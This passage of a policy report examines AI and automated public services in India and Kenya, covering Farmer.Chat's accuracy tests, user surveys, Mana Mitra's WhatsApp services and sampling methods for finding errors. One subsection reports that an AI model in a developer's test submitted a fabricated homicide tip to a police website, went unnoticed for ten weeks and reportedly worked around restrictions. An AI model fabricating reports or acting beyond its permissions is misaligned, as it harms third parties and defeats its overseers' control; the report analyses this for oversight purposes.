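Extra training nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall, but even the most complete model left out about 41% of the experts' facts. Llama 3 8B had high precision because it stated very few facts. In a blind comparison of GPT-4o Mini's answers with and without the extra training, agronomists preferred the trained version in 203 of 308 cases. They could not call a tie, which may have exaggerated the margin.

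The researchers accept the loss of precision because they think leaving out a safety warning or a dose is riskier than including a slightly inaccurate recommendation. That seems right for warnings, but for doses it depends on the size of the error. A farmer may read the label or ask someone if the chatbot gives no dose, but has less reason to if it confidently gives a wrong one.

On 200 pesticide questions, contradictions fell from 3.2% to 1.4% with extra training and a second model that rewrote the facts as a conversational answer. That is a drop from about six contradictions to three, too few to establish an improvement. Each version gave at most two doses that were more than double the recommended amount. Two in 200 is 1%, and at that rate a service answering 100,000 pesticide questions would give about 1,000 seriously wrong doses, but the sample is too small to show whether the true rate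 is close to 1%.

These error rates also aren't for Farmer.Chat itself, because the researchers tested models that have since been superseded, mostly in English and without the document search that the live service uses. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, and the search may prevent others. But tests with typed English questions can't detect the speech and translation errors that a Hindi speaker would face.

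### What a test set leaves out

Many farming questions have no single right answer. The right amount of fertiliser depends on what grew in the field before, what the farmer has already applied and what she can afford, so an answer can match an expert's facts and still be wrong for a particular field. The four experts who reviewed answers for Digital Green agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and other quantities, but less often on matters such as timing or whether to use chemicals at all.

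A chatbot's advice can also be correct but useless if the farmer can't act on it. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer whose chatbot correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she can't afford. This problem seems to be common. In a survey of more than 800 users of the chatbots that Collis and colleagues studied, half of those who hadn't followed the advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the supplies.

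Outdated guidance is harder to catch because the test may be outdated too. Pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. If the expert's answer and the chatbot's documents both date from before a ban, the chatbot will get full marks for recommending the banned product. Somebody has to keep updating both the test and the documents.

There is also less evidence about how well the chatbot answers rare questions. Digital Green's four reviewers gave priority to the roughly 20% of question types that account for 70% of the volume, though they also selected some unusual ones. This is a sensible use of their time, but it leaves the remaining questions less thoroughly checked. GPT-4o Mini did worse where training data were sparse, even after extra training. Its combined score for recall and precision averaged 58.5% for maize and 47.1% for vegetables, and fell to 22.7%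 for when to harvest vegetables.

Watching people use the software reveals other problems. *Beyond the model*, by Kpodo and colleagues, describes an advice app whose users kept pressing the words beside the buttons instead of the buttons themselves. Users did this even with the button for changing the language, and no test of the model's knowledge would reveal the problem. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services insights from FarmerChat in India and Kenya* describes a project running from 2025 to 2027 in which researchers watch farmers and advisers use Farmer.Chat in the field and note what confuses them.

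### From government advisers to farmers

Digital Green's launch statement offered Farmer.Chat to "any government extension agent or farmer", so farmers could use it directly from the start. But Digital Green relied heavily on advisers to introduce it. In Kenya, early users included the ministry's advisers and "lead farmers", experienced growers who each pass information to 15 to 30 others. Digital Green later moved the chatbot from the messaging service Telegram to its own app, and its *How We Work* now emphasizes giving farmers "direct access to answers".

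An adviser could reject a dose that looked wrong, or ask about the crop and soil before passing it on. Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that advisers and lead farmers often tried the advice on a small part of their own land before recommending it. A bad answer might then ruin only a few rows of one person's beans. An adviser who heard the same complaint from several farmers could also tell Digital Green that something was wrong, while a farmer using the app alone would see only the results in her own field.

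This safeguard was never very strong. Advisers told the researchers that they wanted a chatbot because farmers often asked about things beyond the advisers' expertise. Some users trusted the chatbot completely. One lead farmer said, "The answers are 100% correct." Any mistake she passed on could reach all the farmers she advised.

There is also a good case for letting farmers ask a chatbot directly. Government advisers reach only about 10% of farm households in India, according to Pethe. Many farmers get advice from pesticide and fertiliser shops, whose owners profit from what they recommend. For these farmers, a chatbot with a small error rate could be an improvement.

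Advice still spreads when a chatbot gives it directly to farmers. In a 2025 survey of Kenyan users, 79% had shared Farmer.Chat's advice in the previous month, typically with five men and four women. They were doing part of an adviser's job without the training. One user said he confirmed recommendations with a farm-supply shop before applying them. That is better than no check, but it leaves the decision partly to someone with a product to sell.

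A chatbot could bring back some of the protection where mistakes are most dangerous. For pesticides, it could show the dose exactly as printed on the approved label instead of letting a language model write the number. It could also pass uncertain cases to an agronomist, as DG-EVAL recommends. Handling these referrals would still require staff, but far fewer than an adviser for every village.

### Why satisfied users don't prove the advice is right

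The company 60 Decibels surveyed 450 randomly selected people in Kenya by phone for its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). All had used the service at least once since January. Of these, 94% said the answers to their questions were complete, 82% found the recommendations "very trustworthy", and 78% said the advice had made their farming season "much better".

However, 61% said all or most of the information was new to them. That is a good reason to use a chatbot, but it left them little basis for judging whether the information was right. Better rain might also explain a better season. 83% had never used a similar service, so they had little to compare this one with.

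Of the 450, only eight complained of inaccurate information. Errors may be rare, or farmers may not recognise them. If a crop fails after spraying, the farmer can't easily tell whether the dose, the weather or an existing disease caused it. CGAP's *Beyond chat AI powered advice for women farmers* warns that wrong answers can erode trust, especially among low-income women, but they do so only when users realise the answers were wrong.

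Women were more satisfied than men, but a smaller share of them found all the information easy to understand (58%, compared with 66% of men). Women were also more likely to have discovered Farmer.Chat through training sessions, which 60 Decibels suggests may help explain their satisfaction.

The respondents weren't typical farmers either. Half had been to university, a polytechnic or similar, and 72% were men. People with less schooling might find it harder to phrase a question or spot a strange answer.

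The survey went further than most by comparing what farmers did with the advice they had received. 60 Decibels obtained users' recent questions and the chatbot's replies from Digital Green, then asked farmers what they had done. Among the 282 whose actions it could compare with the advice, 39% had followed it fully, 41% partly and 20% not at all. This shows that the chatbot influences what people do. But the comparison doesn't measure whether the advice was correct, so a farmer who sprayed ten times the right dose on Farmer.Chat's advice would count as having followed it fully.

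Agronomists could have used the same records, which covered the last three questions from each of 7,131 users, to measure accuracy by grading a few hundred of the replies. The survey would then have shown how often the advice was sound as well as how often farmers follow it.

### The 600-village trial

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in Kenya's Nakuru County that should show whether the Farmer.Chat chatbot helps farmers overall. Researchers randomly divided 600 villages into four groups of 150. One group gets Farmer.Chat, one gets a short video of a local farmer meant to raise people's ambitions, one gets both and one gets neither. In the Farmer.Chat villages, staff help households install the app and show them how to ask questions.

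The researchers plan to study 3,000 households over two growing seasons. They will measure whether people use farm advice, learn and adopt better practices, and have more say in decisions. They will also measure harvests, income and food security. The app was due to reach villages from November 2025, and the trial is scheduled to end on 31 March 2027. The trial's registry entry gives no early results.

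The trial will be much better evidence of benefit than the survey because it compares similar villages in the same seasons, so good rains would help both groups. But like the trial in Penda's clinics, it could miss rare harm. About 1,500 households should get the app. If one in 200 lost a crop to bad advice, that would be only seven or eight families, and their losses would barely affect the group's average income.

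The registered outcomes don't include the accuracy of the advice or damage caused by following it. The researchers could still ask about crop damage in their surveys and have agronomists review the conversations of any household that reports it. Otherwise they could find that Farmer.Chat raises incomes on average without learning that its advice had ruined some harvests.

### Bharat-VISTAAR

India launched Bharat-VISTAAR in February 2026. Farmers can phone its voice assistant, Bharati, and describe a problem, according to Indian Cooperative's *‘Bharati AI’ Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026). A phone line helps people who can't read or don't own a smartphone. In November 2026, Telangana's government took steps to offer the service in Telugu, the state's main language, Andhrajyothy reported.

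There appears to be no published test of its accuracy. It is also unclear who checks the answers, as opposed to the guidelines behind them, or how often anyone updates the material. Figures for calls or users would show demand for the service but not the quality of its advice. In a national service, even a small error rate could affect many farms, and a mistake in the shared material could reach callers in several states at once.

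The state of Maharashtra has a separate chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, which people downloaded more than 3 million times within a few months. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) explains that it searches material from research institutes and the national agriculture department, and cites the source of each answer. The bank, which supports the project, presents these citations as a reason for farmers to trust the chatbot. They help people who can open and understand the source, but the model could still copy a dose wrongly from the source it cites.

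It is also unclear how a farmer can report bad advice from Bharat-VISTAAR, or whether anyone would warn other callers who had received the same answer. A general helpline could take the complaint, but someone would then need to find the recording, have an agronomist review it and correct the underlying fault. Farmer.Chat's thumbs-down button at least links a complaint to a particular answer, but it doesn't remedy crop losses.

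Neither India nor Kenya appears to have a scheme that compensates farmers who lose a crop after following a chatbot's advice. A farmer could sue, but she would have to prove what the chatbot told her, that she followed it correctly and that this caused the loss. If she got the advice by phone, the operator may hold the only record of the call. She would also have to work out which of the organisations involved was to blame, a question that is just as unsettled for AI Consult.

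The operator could make this easier by sending a text message after every pesticide answer, with the product, the dose, the source and a reference number. The farmer could check the decimal point in the dose before she sprayed, or show the message to someone who reads better. She would also have her own copy of the advice if it turned out to be wrong.

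## Andhra Pradesh: a WhatsApp assistant that handles government transactions

Andhra Pradesh, Telangana's neighbour, takes payments and issues certificates over WhatsApp, the messaging app owned by the American company Meta. A farmer who can ignore a chatbot's advice can't ignore a payment that software has already taken or a certificate it has issued in the wrong name. The state launched the service, Mana Mitra ("our friend" in Telugu), in January 2025 for its roughly 50 million residents. Deccan Herald reported that it began with 161 services in Telugu and English, including electricity bills, bus tickets, temple bookings and municipal complaints.

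By July 2026 the assistant offered 1,126 services from 35 departments, according to Telangana Today's *Andhra’s Mana Mitra whatsapp governance platform expands to offer 1,126 govt services* (2026). The state counted 5.82 million users and 34.2 million "service sessions". It is unclear whether a session means a completed request, so someone who gives up halfway and starts again might be counted as two sessions.

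### Menus, AI and officials

The state built Mana Mitra with Meta and Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company. Most of it seems to be a menu. ThePrint's *99 problems, one-text solution* describes how a person sends "Hi" to a WhatsApp number, then chooses a department and a service.

The agreement with Meta also covered Llama, Meta's language model, according to The Week's *Andhra Pradesh Govt partners with Meta to boost digital public services* (2024). But a year after the launch, officials told ThePrint that AI chatbots were still some months away. In August 2026, Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu directed officials to use an "AI Assistant" to make services more accessible, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Andhra Pradesh* (2026). It is unclear from this report whether an assistant was already running.

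The clearest use of AI is in the state's complaints system, where people can describe a problem in text, pictures or speech. AI helps choose which office receives the complaint and assess the quality of the reply. The state hasn't made clear whether a language model is used for either task.

IT minister Nara Lokesh told the state assembly in March 2025 that Mana Mitra provides services without an officer's intervention, according to The Week's *Andhra to launch 500 govt services via 'Mana Mitra' WhatsApp platform*. This is plausible for tickets but can't be true of every service on the menu. The state doesn't appear to have published a list of services that run without an official, so the last column below is partly inference.

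| Request | How the citizen makes it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill or buy a ticket | Menu | Probably software alone |
| Get a copy of a digital record | Menu | Probably software alone |
| Get a certificate that requires a land inspection | Menu | An official, after a visit |
| Report a blocked road | Text, picture or speech | An official, after AI helps route the complaint |

For now, the menu needs more scrutiny than the AI because the menu handles the money and the documents. Twenty-one temples took in 129 million rupees through it in one month (Viswanath 2026, *21 temples in Andhra Pradesh earn Rs 12.91 crore via Mana Mitra*).

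### From "Hi" to a certificate

One of the most common requests is for an encumbrance certificate, which lists the registered sales and mortgages on a property. Buyers and banks usually want to see one before they buy land or lend against it.

A woman selling a plot would message Mana Mitra, choose the service and enter the plot's details. Lokesh planned to confirm each applicant's identity through Aadhaar. Mana Mitra then passes the request to the department that holds the records. If the records are digital and nobody needs to visit the land, software can find the entry and return the document.

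Lokesh's target was ten seconds, but officials told ThePrint that a request takes up to 24 hours if it concerns one department, and 30 to 45 days if somebody has to inspect the land first. When an inspection is needed, WhatsApp may save the applicant a trip to the office, but she still has to wait for the inspector.

The certificate carries a QR code that links to the state's official portal, so a bank can confirm that the state issued it. This protects well against forgery, but it doesn't check whether the contents are right. If she mistyped the plot number, or the database is missing a mortgage, the scan would still show that the certificate is genuine, even though the information in it is wrong.

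### What changes when software acts

Unlike software that only gives advice, software that acts needs permission to read people's records, take money or change files. Fetching a land certificate requires read access to one registry, while adding a child to a ration card means changing the ration database. A single login with access to everything would make 1,126 services easier to build, but a fault in the ticketing code could then damage ration records.

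Some actions are also hard to undo. The state can refund a bus ticket in full. But if a buyer relied on a certificate that left out a mortgage, he may have paid for land that a bank can seize, and correcting the certificate won't get his money back.

A mistake in Mana Mitra can also repeat across departments, while a clerk who misunderstands a rule affects only the people who come to her counter. The platform's services presumably share an identity check and a payment system, so a fault in either could affect people dealing with all 35 departments on the same day. Up to July 2026 the platform averaged about 65,000 sessions a day, so a fault in one session in 1,000 would affect about 65 sessions a day, few enough for each department to treat its share as isolated complaints.

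Andhra Pradesh's State Data Lake, which pools 55 government databases, shows why it matters whether a system acts or only advises. Using the pooled data, the state flagged 128,000 apparently duplicate housing grants for review. With ration cards, it went further and removed 161,000 people it had identified as dead. Most presumably were dead, but it is unclear whether anyone checked before removing them. If the software confused a living woman with a dead neighbour, as Telangana's confused a rickshaw puller with a car owner, she might not find out until the ration shop turned her away.

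The state also identified 17,547 pension "anomalies" and estimated that resolving them could save 842 million rupees a year. That is almost exactly 4,000 rupees a month per anomaly, which looks like a full pension. If so, the state assumed in its estimate that every anomaly is a pension it shouldn't be paying.

### Five controls

Systems that act call for at least five controls. Andhra Pradesh may have more of them than it has made public.

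| Control | What it would mean for Mana Mitra | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The ticket service can sell tickets but can't open ration records | No published rules, apparently |
| Confirmation by the citizen | The chat shows the plot number and fee, then waits for a yes | Citizens choose the service themselves; it is unclear whether they confirm the details |
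| A log of each act | The state records what the software did, when and at whose request | The state counts sessions and tracks complaints as tickets; it is unclear what else it records |
| A way to undo it | The state cancels a wrong certificate and warns those who relied on it | The QR link could show that a certificate is no longer valid, but there appears to be no published procedure |
| A named official | The citizen knows who must answer for a wrong act | The Real Time Governance Society, a state agency, runs the platform; there appears to be no published list of officials responsible for each service |

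Each of these confirmations adds a step, and Prakhar Jain, who heads the agency, told ThePrint that he wants some services to ask fewer questions. People who have to confirm everything also tend to press "yes" without reading. It would make sense to require confirmation only for payments and for changes that are hard to reverse.

Vota (2026), in *Please Build Social Services for AI Agents That Finish the Job*, proposes that a citizen prove her identity once, then give an AI agent a revocable mandate for a limited task. Vota has in mind agents that work for citizens, but a state's own assistant could use the same method. The woman selling her plot could authorise one search of the land registry and nothing else.

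Vota concedes that such agents could flood public offices with requests. Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to claims that people wrote with AI. If AI made land inspections in Andhra Pradesh as easy to request, the 45-day wait could grow much longer. Vota proposes tying each mandate to one verified person so that a ministry can limit how many claims each person makes.

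### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A log helps only if somebody reads it in time. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from the American developer Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the website gave no description.

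Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who had known nothing about it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable".

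The tip did little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". But Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the tip, even though it had the logs, the specialists and good reason to look.

The permissions were also too loose. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but they didn't bar it from submitting forms. Because it is hard to list every harmful act in advance, such as sending a false murder tip, a safer design has software outside the model block every form except those on an approved list. The block shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation, because Anthropic's report also describes Claude working around restrictions. The company has since turned off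 live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Mana Mitra's menus can't generate a false witness statement, so this risk would arise only if the state let a language model fill in forms. But the delay would matter for any kind of fault. At Mana Mitra's average volume, a fault in one session in 1,000 would affect about 4,700 sessions in 72 days. Citizens would report some faults sooner, such as failed payments, but they are less likely to notice a wrong change to a record they seldom look at.

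### Complaints that reach the wrong office

According to *WhatsApp Governance Falls Short On Major Issues*, a Deccan Chronicle report from the service's first year, Mana Mitra was useful in Kurnool, a city in the west of the state, for certificates, applications, taxes and bills, but not for bigger problems. Complaints went to local offices called sachivalayams, and some people couldn't work out which one covered their area. A complaint sent to the wrong office stayed there unresolved until it moved up to the district.

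Reaching the right office didn't always help either. A new drain needs approvals, cost estimates and a tender, which are beyond a sachivalayam employee's powers. One employee said senior officials sometimes passed such complaints down for "quick resolution", and the system then showed them as pending with the local office. A resident who wanted a drain blamed the delay on staff negligence. So naming a responsible official isn't enough unless that person has the power to fix the problem.

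The AI that now helps route complaints could reduce the number that reach the wrong office, but it doesn't help when the junior employee who receives a complaint has no budget for drains. Using AI to assess replies could make matters worse if staff learn to write polite, complete answers while the drains still don't get built.

The state's best results come from emergencies. After Cyclone Montha in October 2025, Mana Mitra helped resolve more than 25,000 complaints about problems such as fallen trees, animal carcasses and power cuts, ThePrint reported. Andhrajyothy reported that people used it to report more than 1,500 problems during Cyclone Arnab a year later, and that officials had resolved 95% of the complaints by 31 October. One crew can clear a fallen tree, so fast results are believable. But it is unclear whether "resolved" means that the person who complained agreed the problem was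 fixed or only that an official closed the ticket.

### Office visits, and people without WhatsApp

The state says that Mana Mitra reduces the need to visit government offices. This is very likely true for someone paying a bill, but the published figures measure sessions and users, not office visits. ThePrint's main example of a satisfied user is a man who arranged a family trip to a temple. He works in the state's revenue department and heard about the service from colleagues, so he may have found it easier to use than most people would.

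Putting a service on a menu also doesn't simplify the procedure behind it. In June 2026, 17 months after the launch, Lokesh was still telling officials to remove hurdles in issuing caste and income certificates, and he wanted it to be easier to add family members to a ration card (Viswanath, 2026, *Intensify awareness on Mana Mitra*).

The 5.82 million users are about 12% of the state's residents. That figure understates the platform's reach, since children don't apply for certificates and one adult can handle a whole family's business. But the people it misses are probably not random. A blog post from the Indian School of Business lists unequal access to smartphones and poor digital literacy, especially in rural areas, as obstacles to governing through WhatsApp. There appears to be no published breakdown of users by income, sex or district.

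Voice services could help people who can't read, but they have been slow to arrive. In March 2025 Lokesh promised AI voice services within 100 days. ThePrint still described them as a future feature about a year after the launch, though Devdiscourse's *Mana Mitra* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the platform supported voice commands. In June 2026, according to Samritan's *CM Naidu Calls For Citizen-Friendly Services* (2026), Naidu told officials to make sure they also dealt with complaints sent as voice messages, which suggests they were not yet handling these as reliably as typed ones.

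People without WhatsApp can presumably still go to an office. They would lose out if the state cut counter staff because of Mana Mitra's success, though there is no evidence that it has.

### Dependence on Meta

Telangana Today reported that Lokesh said Meta charged nothing to collaborate on the launch. It is unclear whether that covers the continuing cost of messages or how long the arrangement lasts. Free help made the service easier to start, but the state has since put more than a thousand services on one company's app. Andhra Pradesh would have little control if Meta raised its prices, changed its rules for business accounts or suffered an outage.

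Andhra Pradesh is in a better position than Kenya's health insurance agency, which doesn't own the software it runs on. The state's departments hold the records and could offer the same services through a website or a counter. Without WhatsApp, the state would lose the convenience of an app that people already have and know how to use. *CM Naidu pushes tech-driven governance and clean drives* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that Naidu ordered a mobile app under the Mana Mitra name in June 2026. The app would give the state a second channel if people install it.

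Privacy is a separate problem. Jain told ThePrint that the state keeps all its data in a centre in Amaravati, its capital, to prevent phishing and fraud. Central storage can protect those records, but it won't stop a fraudster from posing as Mana Mitra from another number and asking for someone's Aadhaar details. Such a message looks less suspicious as people do more government business on WhatsApp.

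### Ayushman Sarathi

India's central government has adopted the same approach for PM-JAY, its public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 Health Minister JP Nadda launched Ayushman Sarathi, a WhatsApp chatbot that lets people check whether they are eligible, apply for an insurance card, download it, link it to Aadhaar and register a complaint, according to Prokerala's *JP Nadda launches Ayushman Sarathi WhatsApp Chatbot, unified Drug Registry* (2026). The chatbot connects directly to the scheme's systems. The launch announcement did not mention a language model, so this chatbot too may rely mostly on menus.

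The chatbot covers one scheme instead of 35 departments, which should make it easier to limit its permissions and find the official responsible. It also lets people lock and unlock their insurance cards, so a patient who locks hers by mistake can presumably unlock it in the same chat, without waiting for an official. A wrong answer about eligibility could do more harm, because a family wrongly told it isn't covered may never apply. The health ministry expects the chatbot to reduce reliance on office visits and call centres, but that family would need to visit an office or phone a call centre to find out that the answer was wrong.

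## How errors came to light, and how a small staff can find them sooner

The first published evidence of errors in each of the seven deployments appears to have come from charities, reporters, researchers or the systems' own developers rather than from a government. Some of it took years to produce.

| Deployment | Who first documented errors | How long after launch | With what data |
|---|---|---|---|
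| Telangana's record matching | Families and a charity, then reporters | Four years to a court case, about eight to the main press investigation | Refusals, a car's registration number, home visits |
| India's identity checks for food | Economists (fingerprints); workers and reporters (faces) | About ten months; under six months | A survey of 890 households; visits to nutrition centres |
| Togo's phone model | The researchers who built it | Under two years | A survey they ran before the rural launch |
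| Kenya's health premiums | Consultants, in private; then journalists | Before launch; 19 months | New household data; the 2021 national survey |
| AI Consult in Nairobi | Penda's staff and outside doctors | First month | Alert logs and patient records |
| Farmer.Chat | Its developer, Digital Green | About a year | Test questions and farmers' conversations |
| Mana Mitra | A newspaper | Under a year | Interviews in one city |

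Togo's phone model and AI Consult are the only cases here in which somebody planned from the start to measure errors. Togo's researchers surveyed people before the first rural payment, and Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for half its clinicians. In Telangana, by contrast, a charity had to start with one family that had been refused and trace the error to a stranger's car. In Kenya, Lighthouse Reports and its partners spent more than ten months on their investigation.

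Outsiders were often the first to report errors publicly, but officials sometimes knew about them earlier. Consultants warned Kenya's health insurance agency before the launch. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana* (Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi, 2024) reports that the state government knew its profiles were faulty and did not fix them.

Almost nobody checked a random sample of the people a system had turned away. Researchers came closest in Jharkhand, where they estimated how many deleted ration cards belonged to real households. Telangana's court-ordered review covered only families who came forward, and nobody appears to have phoned a sample of the Togolese applicants who never got a payment.

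Governments should ask people what they received rather than wait for complaints, because people who know they were shortchanged may not complain. Indians registered only 8,292 complaints about the national food ration system between 2012 and 2016, according to Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*. The system serves hundreds of millions of people, and an earlier study had estimated that about a third of the food never reached them.

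### Three hundred phone calls

Suppose a welfare department assigns three staff to phone a random sample of the people it refused last year. Each completes five calls a day, which leaves time to redial missed numbers and compare the answers with the files. In 20 working days they reach 3 × 5 × 20 = 300 people. If checks confirm that the department should have accepted 24 of them, then an estimated 24 / 300 = 8% of last year's refusals were wrong.

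The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 300) = 0.031

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 5% to 11%. If the department refused 50,000 people, it wrongly refused between 2,500 and 5,500. The calculation barely depends on the size of the programme, so 300 calls would be about as informative for 5 million refusals as for 50,000.

A phone call can't always settle whether a refusal was wrong, since someone who lost a benefit for owning a car has a reason to deny owning it. But the calls reduce the number of visits needed. If 60 of the 300 dispute the reason for their refusal, an official can visit only those 60.

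The department should sample approvals separately from refusals. If it approved 90,000 applications and refused 10,000, a single random sample of 300 would include only about 30 refusals. At an 8% error rate, two or three of those would be wrong, which is too few to learn much from.

If staff sample refusals and approvals separately, they need to weight each error rate by the number of decisions in that group before combining the two. Suppose 8% of 10,000 refusals and 4% of 90,000 approvals are wrong. That makes 800 wrongful refusals and 3,600 wrongful approvals, or 4.4% of all decisions. Averaging the two rates without weighting them would give 6%.

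The department also needs a list of refusals to sample from, including failed scans and deleted names. Keeping old copies of the beneficiary list costs almost nothing, and comparing two copies shows whose names were removed.

When software marks someone as dead, the record is especially easy to check. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes how Haryana's Family ID database marked living people as dead. Andhra Pradesh has removed 161,000 supposedly dead people from its ration cards. Its staff could phone the numbers on a sample of those records and ask to speak to the person listed as dead.

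### When a sample contains no errors

Suppose agronomists read 300 randomly chosen chatbot answers and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful answers in a million.

If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the sample size. That limit is about 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. Getting it down to 0.01% takes a sample of 30,000, and few agencies could pay agronomists to read that many.

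Staff can get more from the same 300 by reading the answers that could do the most damage. Suppose 50,000 of the million answers give a pesticide dose. If a sample of 300 from that group contains no harmful doses, the whole group probably contains no more than about 500. The sample gives no information about the other 950,000 answers, but a bad planting date is usually less dangerous than ten times the right dose of insecticide.

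### Lot quality assurance sampling

A sample of 300 people can describe a whole state, but it can't show which districts are doing badly. Spread over 30 districts, it includes only ten people from each. Lot quality assurance sampling solves this by sorting districts into those that pass and those that fail, without measuring the exact rate in each.

The method comes from factories of the 1920s, where inspectors checked a few items from each batch, or "lot", and rejected the lot if too many were defective. Health researchers adapted it in the 1980s. *Using LQAS to Monitor and Manage Vaccination Programs* (Valadez, Vollmer and colleagues, 2026) explains how a health manager can use it. The manager chooses a target, such as vaccinating 80% of children, and an unacceptably low level, usually 30 percentage points below the target. Staff then check 19 randomly chosen children in each area, and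 the area passes if at least 13 have had the vaccine.

The binomial formula gives the chance that an area passes:

| True share of children vaccinated | Chance that the area passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 65% | 48% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 1% |

The test is good at separating areas that meet the target from those that are failing badly, but an area in between is about as likely to pass as to fail. A pass therefore doesn't prove that an area has reached 80%, and a manager should be wary of rewarding or punishing anyone for a single result.

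In Kumbotso, a local government area in northern Nigeria, a team used the method in all 11 wards and chose 19 places in each to interview families. A team in Mali used even smaller areas, each matching one community health worker's zone, so it could find pockets of low coverage within the area served by one clinic. It dropped one district because of insecurity. When every area is in the sample, managers can combine the results, weighted by population, to estimate overall coverage.

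A food department could use the same rule to ask whether eligible families received last month's ration. Staff would start from households rather than the department's records, so they could also find people who had never applied.

But a sample of 19 people is too small to detect rarer errors reliably. If 8% of a district's refusals are wrong, about one in five samples of this size will contain no wrongful refusals.

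HIV clinics in Malawi offer a better model. Each quarter, supervisors compared every patient's treatment card with the clinic's register, which took an estimated 374 team-hours nationwide. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* (Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues, 2012) tested whether supervisors could check 76 random cards per clinic and do the full comparison only where they found at least seven discrepancies. The researchers wanted clinics where 95% of records matched to pass and those where 85% or less matched to fail.

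Across 19 clinics, this would have cut the checking time from 28.5 hours to about 8. All 16 clinics that met the 95% standard passed, and the one below 85% failed. But errors in the clinics that passed stayed in the national figures, which still undercounted patients on one substitute treatment by 9.7%. A stricter rule, which required a full comparison after three discrepancies, reduced the undercount to 3.1% but took more than 13 hours. A welfare department could check 76 cancelled cards per district the same way, and fully review only the districts that fail.

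All of this depends on choosing people at random. Interviewing whoever lives near the clinic or the ration shop is quicker, but those people probably have the fewest problems. Interviewing 19 neighbours is also risky, because one broken scanner could affect them all. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* notes that the usual calculation assumes a simple random sample, so a team that interviews people in clusters generally needs a larger sample.

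### Calls to Telangana's farmers

Telangana has shown that a state government can run phone monitoring on a large scale. In May 2018 it began handing out cheques worth about $0.9 billion to 5.7 million landowning farmers, under a scheme called Rythu Bandhu ("friend of the farmer"). Local agricultural officers distributed the cheques at village meetings. The state wanted farmers to have the money before the monsoon, when they buy seeds and hire workers.

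Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, who also ran the Jharkhand experiment, worked with Jeffrey Weaver and the state to test whether phone calls would improve delivery. They randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers. The state's agriculture commissioner told these officers by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of the farmers each officer served, and that they and their supervisors would see the results. The other 376 officers heard nothing. The researchers checked bank records to see which farmers had cashed their cheques.

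| Share of farmers who cashed a cheque | Without monitoring | Effect of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before the monsoon | 69% | +2.4 points |
| At any time | 83% | +1.3 points |
| At any time, quarter with the least land | 68% | +2.2 points |

The effects are small but valuable in such a large programme. An extra 17,771 farmers got their money, and the number who never did fell by 7.8%. The calls in the monitored areas cost about $36,000 and led to roughly $1 million in extra payments, so each additional dollar delivered cost 3.6 cents. Each completed interview cost between $3 and $4, so the 300 calls in the earlier example might cost a little over $1,000. The researchers think the call centre could have done the work for half as much.

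The officers improved because they knew someone would check, not because they learned anything from the calls. The reports from the calls arrived in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash.

The calls were also reasonably accurate. Farmers' answers about whether they had cashed their cheques matched the bank records 89% of the time. But when the researchers compared officers' results in pairs, the phone data gave a different ranking from the bank records 31% of the time, mostly because the samples were small. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that managers can use such data to decide whom to push harder, but that it may not be reliable enough to justify suspending someone.

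The state ran this experiment while its food department was cancelling ration cards without notice. If the department had the affected families' phone numbers, calling a sample of them would have been no harder than calling farmers.

### Audits of Indonesian roads

Audits can change officials' behaviour in a similar way. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. Each normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

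To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and work out how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They compared the likely cost with what each village said it had spent. The threat of an audit cut the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced the missing money by about $468. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for much less, but he didn't test this.

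Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and they rarely justified prosecuting anyone. An auditor could make the same mistake with an AI system by confirming that the ministry had a signed contract and a privacy policy without checking whether the system's decisions were right.

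Neither experiment implies that auditing a model will by itself make it more accurate, because a model gives the same answers whether or not anyone is checking. An audit can only deter people, such as a supplier who sets a careless match threshold or an official who cancels a card without a visit. An audit improves the model only if somebody uses the findings to fix it.

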